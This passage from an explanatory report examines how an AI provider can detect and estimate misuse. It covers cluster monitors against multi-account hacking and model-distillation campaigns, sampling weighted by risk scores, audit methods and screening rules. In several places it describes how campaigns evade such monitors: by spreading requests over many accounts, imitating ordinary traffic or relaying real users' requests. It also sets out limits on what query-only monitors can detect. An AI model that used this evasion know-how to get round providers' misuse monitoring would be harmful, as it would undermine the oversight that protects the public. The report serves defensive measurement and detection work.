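4. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious entries, without duplicates. The monitor calls a reviewing model if the new request is highly suspicious, or if the highest scores in its cluster add up to more than a set threshold.
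5. The reviewing model reads the new request together with the cluster's most suspicious entries, then allows or refuses it. Its instructions give more weight to similar steps in different sessions than to repetition within one.

Under the second rule in step 4, several moderate scores from different accounts can trigger a review that none of them would trigger alone. Step 3 keeps the monitor fast by comparing each request with a limited number of cluster centres instead of every earlier conversation. The added delay is negligible for about 99% of requests, and most of it falls on the few that go to the reviewing model.

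Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on 50 simulated hacking campaigns, each spread over several accounts. They mixed these into 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations, taken mostly from records of AI agents writing software or using websites. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. The standard monitor in the table uses the same small model but judges each context separately.

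| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Cluster | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Cluster | 66% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Standard | 85% | 9.0% |
| 100 | Cluster | 85% | 4.3% |

The cluster monitor also caught campaigns about 30% earlier. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the slowest detections came after about 25 harmful steps, compared with 37 for the standard monitor. The researchers counted a missed campaign as running to its end, so part of this gain comes from catching more campaigns.

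The advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large, and real misuse is much rarer than in these tests. The imaginary provider has about 2,000 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Even at the lowest false positive rate in the table, the monitor would refuse about 147,000 harmless conversations a week. The test also doesn't show how often the monitor would flag a team of legitimate security testers, whose accounts might well resemble one another.

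Six people who knew exactly how the monitor worked then spent two months trying to defeat it. They found that ambiguous conversations could stay in a cluster too long and cause false alarms, so the researchers changed how clusters store and rank their evidence. The monitor was also useful against ordinary jailbreaks, because people who develop jailbreaks tend to reuse variants across accounts. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide some of the evidence.

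### What queries alone can reveal

In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, independent researcher Khilar (2026) studied what a provider can detect when no device, network or payment data links the accounts. Khilar used the public WildChat logs and treated each IP address as an account. In the main tests, 50 simulated campaign accounts replaced some of the real ones, and each sent about as many queries as a typical user.

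The monitor summarises the topics of each account's queries and compares them with normal traffic from the previous four weeks. It then looks for a group of accounts whose topics differ from the norm in the same direction. It raises an alarm if that group stands out more than almost any group did in past weeks.

Khilar designed the monitor using one set of weeks, then tested it once on 17 later weeks. Three versions of the monitor caught simple campaigns, which drew their prompts from a mathematics data set, in 86% to 100% of the later weeks, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks. On the earlier weeks, monitors that judged accounts one at a time had caught almost none of these campaigns. When the campaigns partly imitated ordinary use, the most robust version still caught them in 50% to 96% of weeks, but the other two caught none.

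Khilar attributes these results to the behaviour of honest users. Hundreds of students can ask about the same problem before a homework deadline, and a company's software may send similar prompts from several accounts. A campaign is visible only if it stands out more than the most coordinated group of honest users in the same week.

This sets a limit that no cleverer monitor can overcome. Suppose that a harmless group with exactly the same pattern as the campaign appears in a share π of ordinary weeks, and that the provider accepts false alarms in at most a share α of weeks. A monitor that sees only the queries must treat the campaign and the harmless group alike. It can therefore catch the campaign in at most

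α / π

of weeks. If α is 1% and such a group appears in one week out of five, the monitor can catch the campaign at most 5% of the time.

A small difference from ordinary groups makes detection slower but not impossible. If weekly scores are independent, the best possible test needs on average about

ln(1/α) / D

weeks, where D measures how much the scores in weeks with a campaign differ from those in other weeks. With α at 1% and D at 0.5, this is about nine weeks. Halving D doubles the wait.

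The monitor detects coordinated interest in an unusual topic, which may not be distillation. In the earlier weeks, harmless groups running a standard mathematics test from three or ten accounts triggered one version of the monitor about 80% of the time, as often as distillation did. An alarm is therefore only a reason to investigate. The groups that this version flagged consisted almost entirely of campaign accounts, but they included only 12% to 31% of the campaign accounts.

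A more serious problem is that the simulated campaigns made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each test. When their share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms low. A campaign of 50 accounts on a service with 100,000 would be 0.05% of the total. In larger simulated populations, the campaign's accounts still scored above the alarm threshold when Khilar tested them as a group, but the detector no longer picked out the right accounts to test.

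Some campaigns may be impossible to detect from their queries. Moonshot's 5,380 accounts passed on to Claude requests from Moonshot's own customers, who thought they were using Moonshot's model. If these requests follow the same pattern as those of Claude's real users, only other kinds of evidence can distinguish the two.

Evading the monitor did make the collected material less useful for training. Khilar trained a small model on the material each simulated campaign would have collected. Material from campaigns that escaped every detector improved the model's mathematics at most 42% as much as material from an easily detected campaign. This result comes from one small model and one test, and it would not apply to a company that can relay real users' requests.

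The study used consumer chats, and coordination may be higher or lower in business traffic. Khilar wrote down 184 predictions before running the experiments and published all of them, including the 74 that failed. That makes the work easier to check, but nobody has yet repeated it on a provider's own logs.

### Starting a search from a random conversation

A campaign's chance of appearing in a random sample of conversations depends only on how many conversations it has in total, so spreading them over more accounts doesn't reduce that chance. Suppose a campaign at the imaginary provider has 5,000 innocent-looking conversations a week, spread over 1,000 accounts. A sample of 0.1% of traffic would include five of them on average and have a 96% chance of including at least two.

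A reviewer who read those five separately would find nothing wrong. But the provider could search its stored traffic for close matches to each sampled conversation and count the accounts they came from. The sampled conversation doesn't need to look suspicious. Brown and colleagues' monitor, by contrast, sends a cluster to the reviewing model only after some of its requests have received high enough suspicion scores, so a campaign whose requests all score near zero would go unreviewed.

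Khilar provides some evidence that such a search can find unknown accounts from known ones. Starting with 30% of a campaign's accounts and adding those with the most similar topics recovered 96% to 100% of them. But Khilar set the thresholds with hindsight and assumed that the campaign's size was known. Five sampled accounts out of 1,000 would be a much weaker start, and nobody has published a test of a search from so few.

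The method suits large campaigns, since a campaign with 50 conversations a week would rarely appear in the sample. The method also requires stored text, and it intrudes on the privacy of everyone who has made a similar request, as well as the users in the sample.

Many random seeds will have close matches for harmless reasons. These matches show how coordinated ordinary traffic is, and therefore how unusual a cluster must be to deserve attention. Khilar recommends that providers measure this before building a monitor, and keep measuring it. By one measure, coordination among ordinary users roughly doubled between two periods of the WildChat logs. Khilar also advises keeping an unchanged copy of older traffic for comparison, since a monitor that learns only from recent weeks may treat an existing campaign as normal.

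Auditors can also use randomisation to test whether accounts are working together. Khilar proposes slowing down a suspected group during randomly chosen periods and checking whether its work moves to other accounts. In simulations, the test exposed every campaign that moved its work, but it took twelve weeks and also flagged honest teams with backup accounts 82% to 98% of the time.

Before banning a cluster, a provider needs to know how many innocent people are in it. Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic takes no automatic action based on Clio's clusters alone, partly for this reason. Reviewers could examine a random sample of 60 accounts from a cluster of 1,000. If all 60 belonged to the campaign, the innocent share would be no more than about 5% by the rule of three, so banning the whole cluster could still mean 50 wrongful bans.

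## Sampling in proportion to a risk score

A provider can give suspicious conversations a higher chance of selection in a random sample, then correct for the difference when it estimates the total. If it knows each conversation's chance of selection, the estimate is still unbiased and can be much more precise for the same number of reviews. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

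The selection probability p_i is the chance that a single random draw picks conversation i. Inverse-probability weighting counts each sampled conversation in proportion to 1/p_i. A conversation with a tenth of the usual chance of being picked therefore counts ten times as much, because it represents ten times as many unread conversations.

The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, which Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz published in 1943, applies this to draws with replacement, in which the same item can come up twice. After n draws,

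estimated total = (1/n) × Σ (y_i / p_i)

where y_i is the quantity of interest. For misuse, y_i is 1 if the conversation is harmful and 0 if it isn't.

Penn State's *Unequal Probability Sampling* uses the formula to estimate the number of palm trees on 100 islands, choosing islands in proportion to their area. Four draws give estimates of 1,400, 1,000, 1,000 and 1,250 trees, which average 1,162.5. The estimates are close because larger islands have more trees. Misuse is harder to estimate because most conversations, even suspicious ones, give an estimate of zero.

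Suppose a classifier divides 10,000 conversations into 1,000 suspicious ones, of which 200 are harmful, and 9,000 ordinary ones, of which 90 are harmful. Each of 200 draws picks one of the two groups with equal chance, then a random conversation from that group. The selection probability is 1/2,000 for a suspicious conversation and 1/18,000 for an ordinary one. On average, reviewers find 20 harmful conversations among the suspicious ones and one among the ordinary ones. That is 10.5% of the sample, although the true prevalence is 2.9%. The weighted estimate is correct:

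(20 × 2,000 + 1 × 18,000) / 200 = 290

The standard error, which measures how far estimates typically fall from the truth, is about 98 conversations, compared with 119 for 200 uniform draws.

A bad classifier would make this estimate less precise but would not bias it, because the weights depend only on how the provider drew the sample. If the score were unrelated to harm, 2.9% of each group would be harmful. Reviewers would find 2.9 harmful conversations in each group on average, and the weighted estimate would still average 290. But its standard error would rise to 153, higher than with uniform sampling.

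A related formula, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, counts each distinct sampled item once and divides its value by π_i, the chance that the item appears in the sample. It also works when sampling without replacement.

### Why every conversation needs some chance

Weighting cannot correct for conversations that had no chance of selection. If the imaginary provider sampled only flagged conversations, its estimate would always leave out the 500 harmful ones that its classifier misses. The Australian standard-setter AUASB likewise requires financial auditors to select items so that every unit in the population has a chance of selection.

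A provider can accidentally exclude conversations from sampling. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes how YouTube uses past samples to estimate the share of violations at each classifier score. If those samples contained no violations in a range of low scores, a simple calculation would put that range's risk at zero, and the system would never sample it again. The estimate would then miss offenders who learned to get low scores.

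An item's chance of being reviewed can also change if reviewers don't finish the sample. If they start with the highest scores and run out of time, the unreviewed items will mostly have low scores. Liu's remedy is to calculate the harmful share separately for each range of scores, using only the reviewed items, and then weight each range by its share of all traffic. This works if the reviewed and unreviewed items in a range are equally likely to be harmful.

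Correct selection probabilities don't remove other errors. Leipus (2026), in *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms*, simulated whole moderation systems, including mistakes by classifiers and human moderators. Targeted sampling made the estimates less variable but could bias them when the classifier's error rates or thresholds didn't suit the true prevalence.

### How strongly to favour high scores

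Liu shows that each conversation's chance of selection should be proportional to the square root of its probability of being harmful, rather than to the probability itself. A conversation that is 100 times as likely to be harmful as another should be ten times as likely to be selected.

At the imaginary provider, 4.3% of flagged conversations are harmful, compared with about 0.005% of unflagged ones. A flagged conversation is therefore about 850 times as likely to be harmful, so the square-root rule makes it 29 times as likely to be sampled. The table compares four ways of using 10,000 reviews to estimate the true weekly total of 5,000 harmful conversations. The weight is the number of conversations that each sampled unflagged conversation represents.

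| Chance of selection | Flagged read | Unflagged read | Harmful found | Weight of an unflagged conversation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 104 | 9,896 | 5 | 1,000 | 2,240 |
| Square root of probability | 2,360 | 7,640 | 102 | 1,300 | 920 |
| Half from each group | 5,000 | 5,000 | 216 | 1,980 | 1,040 |
| Proportional to probability | 9,000 | 1,000 | 388 | 9,900 | 2,240 |

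The square-root design is as precise as a uniform sample of about 59,000 conversations. Sampling in proportion to probability finds the most harm but estimates it no better than uniform sampling does, because 1,000 reviews provide very little information about 9.9 million unflagged conversations.

A provider rarely knows these probabilities well, so Liu recommends defensive sampling, which draws a share λ of the sample uniformly, and suggests a λ between 0.1 and 0.5. This caps each item's weight at 1/λ times its weight in a uniform sample. If the imaginary provider drew half of its sample uniformly and half in proportion to probability, no conversation would have a weight above 2,000, and the standard error would fall from 2,240 to about 1,000.

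A sample that works well for measuring one harm may work badly for another. A score for hacking does little to help find fraud, and a provider may want to measure dozens of harms. *Scalable Model-Assisted Multi-Target Estimation in Large Image Collections* (Hamilton, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for counting objects in pictures. Importance sampling did well with few kinds of object or a moderate number of labels. With many kinds or very few labels, sampling uniformly and using the model's predictions to reduce the error of the estimate worked better.

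### When one conversation dominates

Someone who misuses a model only once or twice, in conversations that score low, has an erratic effect on the estimate. Under the last design in the table, reviewers usually don't read such a conversation, so it adds nothing to the estimate, but if they do read it, it counts as about 9,900 harmful conversations.

In about 95% of weeks, that sample would contain no harmful unflagged conversations, and the estimate would be around 4,500. A simple 95% confidence interval would typically run from about 4,050 to 4,950, which excludes the true total. In most of the remaining weeks, the sample would contain exactly one, and the estimate would be about 14,400, so misuse would seem to have tripled.

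*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same problem in tests of language models. A method that produces many more failures can still give a useless estimate if it rarely samples some of the ways the model fails.

Torabi and colleagues' Bayesian method for Facebook avoids this false certainty by adding a fraction of an imaginary violation to each range of scores before counting the labels. Liu cautions that such additions can overstate the rate when violations are rare. In YouTube's version, the size of the addition depends on the width of the overall interval.

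These weights also multiply reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers wrongly label 0.1% of harmless conversations as harmful, the half-and-half sample would contain about five such mistakes among its unflagged conversations. They would add about 9,900 false cases to the estimate, twice the true total, unless experts rechecked the labels and removed the mistakes.

The effective sample size is a common warning sign of uneven weights. It is roughly the number of equally weighted items that would give the same precision. For weights a_i, Leslie Kish's formula is

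effective sample size = (Σ a_i)² / Σ a_i²

Ten items with equal weights have an effective sample size of 10. If one item has a weight of 91 and the others have a weight of 1 each, the effective sample size falls to 1.2.

This measure can mislead when harm is rare because it doesn't depend on which items are harmful. The half-and-half sample has an effective size of only about 5,100, yet it gives a far better estimate than 10,000 uniform reviews. Applying the formula to the harmful conversations alone is more informative. If reviewers found 215 flagged ones and one unflagged one, the effective size of those 216 would be only about ten.

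### Pinterest's daily measurement

Pinterest has used score-weighted sampling every day for more than a year. It measures the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy. Dobi and colleagues describe the process in five steps:

1. Pinterest's safety models give each item viewed that day a risk score. An item without a score gets a typical one, such as the day's median, so that new content stays in the sampling frame.
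2. The system calculates a weight for each item, w = C × (s + ε), where C is the number of views, s is the risk score and ε is a small positive floor. The floor keeps every item's chance above zero.
3. For each item, the system draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and calculates −ln(U)/w. It keeps the items with the smallest results, up to the day's labelling budget. Heavier items tend to get smaller results, and the system needs to go through the data only once.
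4. A language model reads each sampled item with the policy and returns a label, a reason and a confidence level. Staff check a random part of the sample.
5. The system estimates prevalence as a ratio. It adds up the views of violating items, each divided by its selection probability, and divides by the same sum for all sampled items.

Pinterest's models may score an item as risky, but the item counts as a violation only if the language model labels it as one. A single sample provides estimates by country, part of the site and age of content.

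Pinterest keeps the absolute rates secret. At the same labelling budget, including the risk score in the weight multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% in these areas.

Dobi and colleagues also ran a simulation with 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violations, and 10,000 draws per sample. They raised the score to a power γ, so a larger γ favours high scores more strongly.

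| γ | Violations in the sample | Effective size, share of sample | Width of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (score ignored) | 0.5% | not given | about 1.85 |
| 1 (used in production) | 1.9% | 43% | 1 |
| 2 | not given | 8% | about 0.85 |
| 4 | 20% | about 1% | 2.9 |

Raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sample were violations, but a few very large weights dominated the estimates, and the interval was wider than with sampling that ignored the score.

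Weighting in direct proportion to the score worked well here because the score was not a true probability. Violations scored 0.8 on average and other items 0.2, so a typical violation was only about four times as likely to be sampled as a harmless item with the same number of views. A provider whose classifier gave accurate probabilities would need to weight by something less steep, such as the square root of the score.

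The researchers then made the score worse at separating violations from other items. The interval widened by 27% in a moderate case and 63% in a severe one, while the average error stayed within 0.3% of the true rate. The effective sample size barely changed even as the interval widened, so Pinterest also monitors the number of violations in each sample and flags days when a few heavily weighted violations dominate the estimate.

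Pinterest also reuses the labels to estimate the share of violations in each range of scores, then applies those shares to groups of users in product experiments (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026, *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*). In about 300 checks, the method's 95% interval contained the estimate from direct labelling 92% of the time. An AI provider could compare regions or model versions this way without reviewing more conversations, but only if a given score corresponds to about the same chance of a violation in each group.

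Conversations with an AI model usually have no audience, so a provider that wants to estimate the share of harmful conversations would leave views out of the weight. The other steps apply directly, although the reviewing model would have to read private text.

### Selecting by value

Financial auditors have long sampled in proportion to size. In monetary-unit sampling, each unit of money has the same chance of selection, so a claim for €300,000 is ten times as likely to be audited as one for €30,000. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67* (2023) sets out this method for auditing spending from EU funds.

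If auditors choose 50 claims from a total of €100 million, they start with an interval of €2 million (the total divided by the number of selections). They examine every claim larger than the interval. Suppose ten claims are that large and total €40 million. The other 40 selections then have to cover the remaining €60 million, so the interval falls to €1.5 million. If no remaining claim exceeds that, the auditors list the remaining claims, pick a random euro in the first €1.5 million, and select the claim containing it, along with the claims containing each 1.5-millionth euro after it.

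The auditors count errors in the ten largest claims at face value. For the others, they multiply each claim's error rate by the sampling interval. A €300,000 claim with €30,000 of errors has an error rate of 10%, so with an interval of €1.5 million it adds €150,000 to the estimated total.

This works well because an auditor knows the value of each claim in advance, and a €100 claim cannot contain more than €100 of overspending. The harm from a conversation has no such limit, since even a short one could lead to many deaths.

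A provider could use a severity category as a rough substitute for value and review every conversation in the most dangerous category. If that category held 0.05% of traffic, the share that Anthropic's weapons filter flagged, reviewing it would take half of the imaginary provider's capacity. Misjudging severity would not bias the estimate if every other conversation still had some chance of being selected. But a catastrophic conversation that looked trivial would have both a huge weight and huge harm, which would make the estimate extremely unstable.

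The method suits counts of harmful conversations better. An account's volume limits how many harmful conversations it can add to the total, just as a claim's value limits how much error it can add. A provider could examine its largest accounts every period and sample the others with probability proportional to their volume. For very large accounts, it could read a random subsample of conversations, as the Commission allows auditors to do with invoices.

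### Searching around a hit

Thompson (1989), in *Adaptive Cluster Sampling*, developed a method for sampling things that are rare but clustered, such as endangered birds. Observers visit randomly chosen places. When they find a bird, they also search the neighbouring places and continue outwards from each new find. In one illustration, an initial sample of 10 squares on a map of 400 grew to 45.

For model traffic, a conversation's neighbours could be the other conversations on the same account, which reviewers would read after finding a harmful one. A simple average would then overstate prevalence, because the extra conversations come from accounts already known to be harmful. Thompson corrects for this with a modified Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which weights each harmful conversation by one divided by the chance of finding its account. With a uniform initial sample, that chance is the 1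 − (1 − s)^k given earlier for catching a misuser, where s is the fraction of traffic sampled and k is the account's number of harmful conversations. The estimator leaves out harmless conversations that reviewers read only because they had found a harmful one on the same account.

Reviewers at the imaginary provider find about five misusers each week. Reading those misusers' accounts in full would lower the standard error of the total only from about 2,240 to 2,210. Every misuser has 50 harmful conversations, so reading the rest of an account adds little information once reviewers have found the first one.

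Thompson's tests had similar results. On a map with two tight clusters and widely varying counts, adaptive sampling was 2.8 to 13.9 times as efficient as simple random sampling. On another map, where each square was marked only for presence or absence, it was no more efficient unless the initial sample included at least 50 of the 400 squares (12.5%). A provider that reads 0.1% of its traffic is far below that level.

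The method helps much more when severity varies within accounts. Suppose each misuser has 49 conversations that do one unit of harm and one that does 100. A uniform sample rarely includes the severe conversation, so the standard error of total harm is more than twice the total. With adaptive sampling, any of the 50 conversations can lead reviewers to the severe one, and the standard error falls to about 44% of the total. Reviewers have to read only about 240 more conversations.

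Some accounts, such as a reseller's account with thousands of customers, are too large to read in full. In a two-stage design, reviewers first sample a few conversations from each chosen account, then take more from the accounts where they find harm. Salehi and Smith (2005), in *Two-stage sequential sampling*, found that their version was more efficient than conventional sampling in nearly all cases, including for rare events recorded only as present or absent. Brown, Salehi and colleagues (2008), in *An adaptive two-stage sequential design for sampling rare and clustered populations*, made the amount of extra sampling more flexible, so more of it can go where finds are densest.

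Reviewers could also follow links to other accounts, but if finding account A leads to account B, finding B must also lead to A. A search for the ten most similar accounts breaks this rule, because A may be on B's list when B is not on A's. A fixed similarity threshold satisfies it. Reviewers also have to complete each search, or the provider can't calculate the chance of finding the group.

The imaginary provider could also start with a non-uniform sample of 3,000 flagged and 3,000 unflagged conversations. Whenever a reviewer confirms harm, reviewers would then read all of that account's conversations. If the classifier flags 90% of each misuser's harmful conversations, reviewers would find about 73 of the 100 misusers and read about 3,500 more conversations, which is within their capacity. The standard error would be about 300, compared with 920 for the best design that uses only the score.

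That precision depends on the classifier recognising at least some of each misuser's harmful conversations. If it recognises all the harmful conversations from 90 misusers and none from the other ten, the initial sample would miss all ten in about 86% of weeks. The estimate would then be around 4,500, and its narrow confidence interval would not show that a tenth of the harm was missing.

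## How strongly review should favour suspicious accounts

A provider that wants to stop misusers, rather than count them, has good reason to check suspicious accounts more often than others. If reviewers check only the most suspicious accounts, they find more misusers at first but never examine anyone else. How strongly they should favour suspicious accounts depends mainly on how many chances they have to check accounts before the harm happens, and on whether they remember which accounts they have already cleared.

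### The square-root rule

Press analysed this problem for airport security in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (2009). According to Pacific Standard's *Hey TSA, Racial Profiling Doesn’t Work*, Press had seen the same mathematics in computational biology and noticed the parallel when a friend mentioned being constantly pulled out of line at the airport.

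The argument has four premises:

1. Exactly one person in the population is a wrongdoer.
2. The screeners know each person's true probability of being the wrongdoer.
3. They keep no record of whom they have cleared, so they may check the same innocent person repeatedly.
4. They want to find the wrongdoer in as few checks as possible on average.

Applied to accounts, suppose that each check picks account i with probability q_i. If account i belongs to the wrongdoer, reviewers need 1/q_i checks on average to reach it. They don't know which account it is, so they weight each possibility by its probability p_i:

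expected number of checks = Σ (p_i / q_i)

With N accounts and uniform sampling, every q_i is 1/N and the sum is N. If reviewers select accounts in proportion to suspicion, q_i equals p_i, so each of the N terms is 1 and the sum is again N. Proportional selection finds a suspicious wrongdoer quickly, but it takes so long to find an unsuspicious one that the average search is no shorter.

The expected search is shortest when q_i is proportional to the square root of p_i. A small increase in q_i shortens the expected search at a rate of p_i / q_i². If this rate differed between two accounts, reviewers could shorten it further by moving checks towards the account with the higher rate, so at the optimum the rate is the same for every account. The expected number of checks is then (Σ √p_i)², which is never more than N.

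Suppose one of 1,000 accounts belongs to a wrongdoer. Ten suspicious accounts each have a 5% chance of being that account, and the other 990 share the remaining 50%. Each suspicious account is then 99 times as likely as an ordinary one to be the wrongdoer's, so the square-root rule calls for checking it about ten times as often.

| Method | Checks if the wrongdoer is among the ten | Checks if among the 990 | Average | Average if the score is worthless |
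|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Proportional to suspicion | 20 | 1,980 | 1,000 | 1,960 |
| Square root | 110 | 1,090 | 600 | 1,080 |
| In order of suspicion, each account once | 5.5 | 505.5 | 256 | 500 |

The last column assumes that the wrongdoer is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 accounts, regardless of score. The last row violates the assumption that reviewers keep no records.

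The variance of a weighted estimate depends on the same sum of p_i / q_i, so the square root was also the best weight for measuring prevalence.

Graduate Descent's *Sqrt-biased sampling* notes that the square-root rule still holds with several targets, if p_i is each account's own chance of being one. If reviewers recognise misuse on account i only with probability s_i, they should select accounts in proportion to the square root of p_i / s_i, so accounts whose misuse is harder to recognise get more checks. If a misuser on account i would do h_i units of harm between one round of checks and the next, selecting in proportion to the square root of p_i × h_i minimises the expected harm before detection. For the same p_i, an account where misuse would be 100 times as damaging should then get ten times as many checks.

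### When the first offence matters most

Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, objected that Press had chosen the wrong aim. Someone who carries a bomb onto a plane doesn't come back through security, so screeners gain nothing from a short average search over many passages. They need to minimise the chance that the attacker escapes the only check that matters:

chance of escape = Σ (1 − q_i) × p_i

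Here q_i is the chance of checking person i on a single passage. If screeners can check M people, the best plan is to check the M most suspicious with certainty and nobody else.

Meng's example has 880 people, one of them a terrorist, and capacity for 220 checks. Forty people each have a 1% chance of being the terrorist, 200 each have a 0.25% chance, and 640 each have a one in 6,400 chance.

- Uniform sampling checks each person with probability 25%, so the terrorist escapes 75% of the time.
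- The square-root rule checks all of the first 40, half of the next 200 and an eighth of the other 640. The terrorist escapes 33.75% of the time.
- Full targeting checks the first 40 and 180 of the next 200. The terrorist escapes 15% of the time.

Meng also corrected an error in Press's formula, which can give a very suspicious person a selection probability above 1 when there are many checks to allocate. The corrected rule checks such people with certainty and divides the remaining checks among everyone else by the square-root rule. So even under Press's own aim, screeners should check the most suspicious people every time when they have enough checks.

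### The number of looks before harm

Between these cases lie offenders who pass several checks before they do harm. If screeners have L independent looks at the same population, the chance of escaping all of them is

Σ (1 − q_i)^L × p_i

When L is above 1, the best plan sets 1 − q_i in proportion to p_i^(−1/(L − 1)) for everyone it checks at all. As L grows, the exponent approaches zero, so the plan approaches uniform sampling. The table applies Meng's formulas to the same 880 people. "Fixed list" means checking the same 220 people at every look.

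| Looks | Best chance of checking the 40 / 200 / 640 | Escape, best plan | Escape, uniform | Escape, square root | Escape, fixed list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% / 90% / 0% | 15% | 75% | 34% | 15% |
| 2 | 98% / 90% / 0% | 10% | 56% | 20% | 15% |
| 5 | 69% / 56% / 12% | 6% | 24% | 7% | 15% |
| 20 | 37% / 32% / 22% | 0.09% | 0.32% | 0.69% | 15% |

Over 20 rounds of screening, someone with a 50% chance of being checked in each round escapes about once in a million times, so screeners gain almost nothing by checking that person more often. Someone with a 12.5% chance escapes 7% of the time. Most of the remaining risk then comes from the people the screeners check least, and uniform sampling beats the square-root rule.

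Suspicion still matters with many looks. In this example, the chance of escape under the best plan is always less than a third of the chance under uniform sampling. But the best plan needs accurate probabilities, and Meng found it remarkable that uniform sampling comes within a constant factor of the best plan without using any probabilities.

### Applying the models to an AI provider

A provider has only one chance to catch a user who needs a single dangerous answer, such as a missing step in making a pathogen. It should therefore check everything its classifier flags as sufficiently suspicious before the user sees the answer.

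A long fraud gives reviewers many looks, but it usually does damage throughout, so being almost certain to catch the fraudster eventually isn't enough. If the damage is about the same every week, the expected total is proportional to the expected time before detection, so Press's aim fits better than Meng's. The formula for many looks suits someone who spends weeks preparing and does no harm until the end, as Anthropic expects most non-experts trying to make a biological weapon would.

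The assumption that past checks go unrecorded rarely holds for an AI provider. Airports can search a traveller they have already cleared because, as Schneier on Security's *Racial Profiling No Better than Random Screening* explains, democracies don't keep records of who has been carefully screened. A provider, however, can record that it reviewed an account and found nothing. In the example with 1,000 accounts, checking each account once in order of suspicion takes 256 checks on average, compared with 600 under the square-root rule.

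A clean review shouldn't exempt an account permanently, since reviewers make mistakes and thieves can take over honest accounts. The provider can lower the account's score instead. If an account has a 5% chance of belonging to a misuser and reviewers recognise misuse 90% of the time, one clean review lowers that chance to about 0.5%. The account then moves down the review queue until new evidence raises its score. If a provider deletes conversations immediately and keeps no record of earlier checks, Press's premise still applies.

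Risk scores are also less accurate in practice than in both models. If the score in the 1,000-account example were uninformative, proportional selection would take almost twice as many checks as uniform sampling, while the square-root rule would take only 8% more. That increase is small compared with the 40% of checks the square-root rule saves when the score is right. Checking each account once is safer still, because a bad score can delay a check but can't prevent it.

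The assumption that users don't respond to the scores is the hardest to defend. Meng lists gaming by terrorists, and coordination between them, among the complications that the mathematics leaves out. If the terrorist in the example learns to look like one of the 640 least suspicious people, the chance of escape with a single look becomes 100% under full targeting, 87.5% under the square-root rule and 75% under uniform sampling. Someone who can imitate anyone will imitate the people whom screeners check least, and only under uniform sampling is everyone equally likely to be checked.

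Few misusers can disguise themselves that well. A fraudster who needs thousands of scam messages has to ask for them, and imitating ordinary use can make the results less valuable, as Khilar's simulated distillation campaigns showed. When choosing which accounts to review, a provider should therefore give the most weight to signs that are hard to hide, such as the total volume of a campaign, and less to those that a user can remove by rewording a prompt.

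### Learning from random tax audits

Random checks can be worthwhile even when they catch few offenders, because the provider can use them to find where its scores are wrong. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long run random and targeted tax audits side by side, as Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) describe in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*.

The IRS's operational audits target returns that are likely to understate tax, and usually examine specific issues. For its National Research Program, the IRS instead draws a random sample from groups defined by income and tax credits, and examines nearly every line of the selected returns. The program covered about 15,000 returns a year when the researchers described it. The IRS uses these research audits, but not the operational ones, to estimate the tax gap (the difference between what people owe and what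 they pay) and to train the model that selects returns for operational audits.

Henderson and colleagues tested whether one set of audits could serve both aims. They treated the research audits from 2006 to 2014 as a complete population, so they knew every result in advance. Each year, a selection method could choose 600 of more than 10,000 returns to audit, with the first two years' choices made at random. The researchers supplied the results to the method a year later, and each year they used the method to estimate the average underpayment across all returns. They repeated the test on 20 subsamples.

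Their own method, adaptive bin sampling, works as follows:

1. A model predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would find.
2. A formula stretches or compresses these predictions. An adjustable setting controls how strongly selection favours high ones.
3. The method sorts the returns into bins with similar transformed scores.
4. For each audit, it picks a bin with probability proportional to the bin's average score, then a random return from that bin.
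5. It estimates the population average by inverse-probability weighting, with a minimum probability for each bin to limit the weights.

In the table, bias is the average error of the estimate across the subsamples, and spread is the estimate's standard deviation, both as a percentage of the true value. Typical error is the square root of bias squared plus spread squared.

| Selection method | Tax found | Bias | Spread | Typical error | Audits that found nothing |
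|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 15% | 53% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 19% | 37% |
| 10% random, estimate from model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 10% | 38% |
| 10% random, estimate from that 10% alone | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38% | 38% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 25% | 38% |

Every targeted method found more than three times as much tax as random selection, and the differences between them were within the uncertainty of the test. Making a tenth of the audits random therefore lost little or no tax, and it reduced the model's bias by almost two-thirds.

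Henderson and colleagues prefer adaptive bin sampling because its estimates are unbiased in theory, which public agencies often require. But in this test, the estimate from the model with 10% random audits was typically closer to the truth. A private provider might reasonably accept a small bias for a steadier estimate, as long as it kept enough random reviews to measure that bias.

The results may overstate how well pure targeting works. All the returns came from a random sample, so even the method that chose only returns with high predictions had varied data to learn from. The researchers warn that this method might not explore enough in a larger population.

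Tax evasion is also far more common than AI misuse. Nearly half of the random audits found at least $200 of unpaid tax, whereas one conversation in 2,000 is harmful at the imaginary provider. If that provider chose a tenth of its 10,000 weekly reviews at random, those reviews would find about 26 harmful conversations a year, and its annual estimate of prevalence would have a margin of error of about 38%. A random tenth would therefore be more useful for finding harm the classifier misses than for measuring prevalence.

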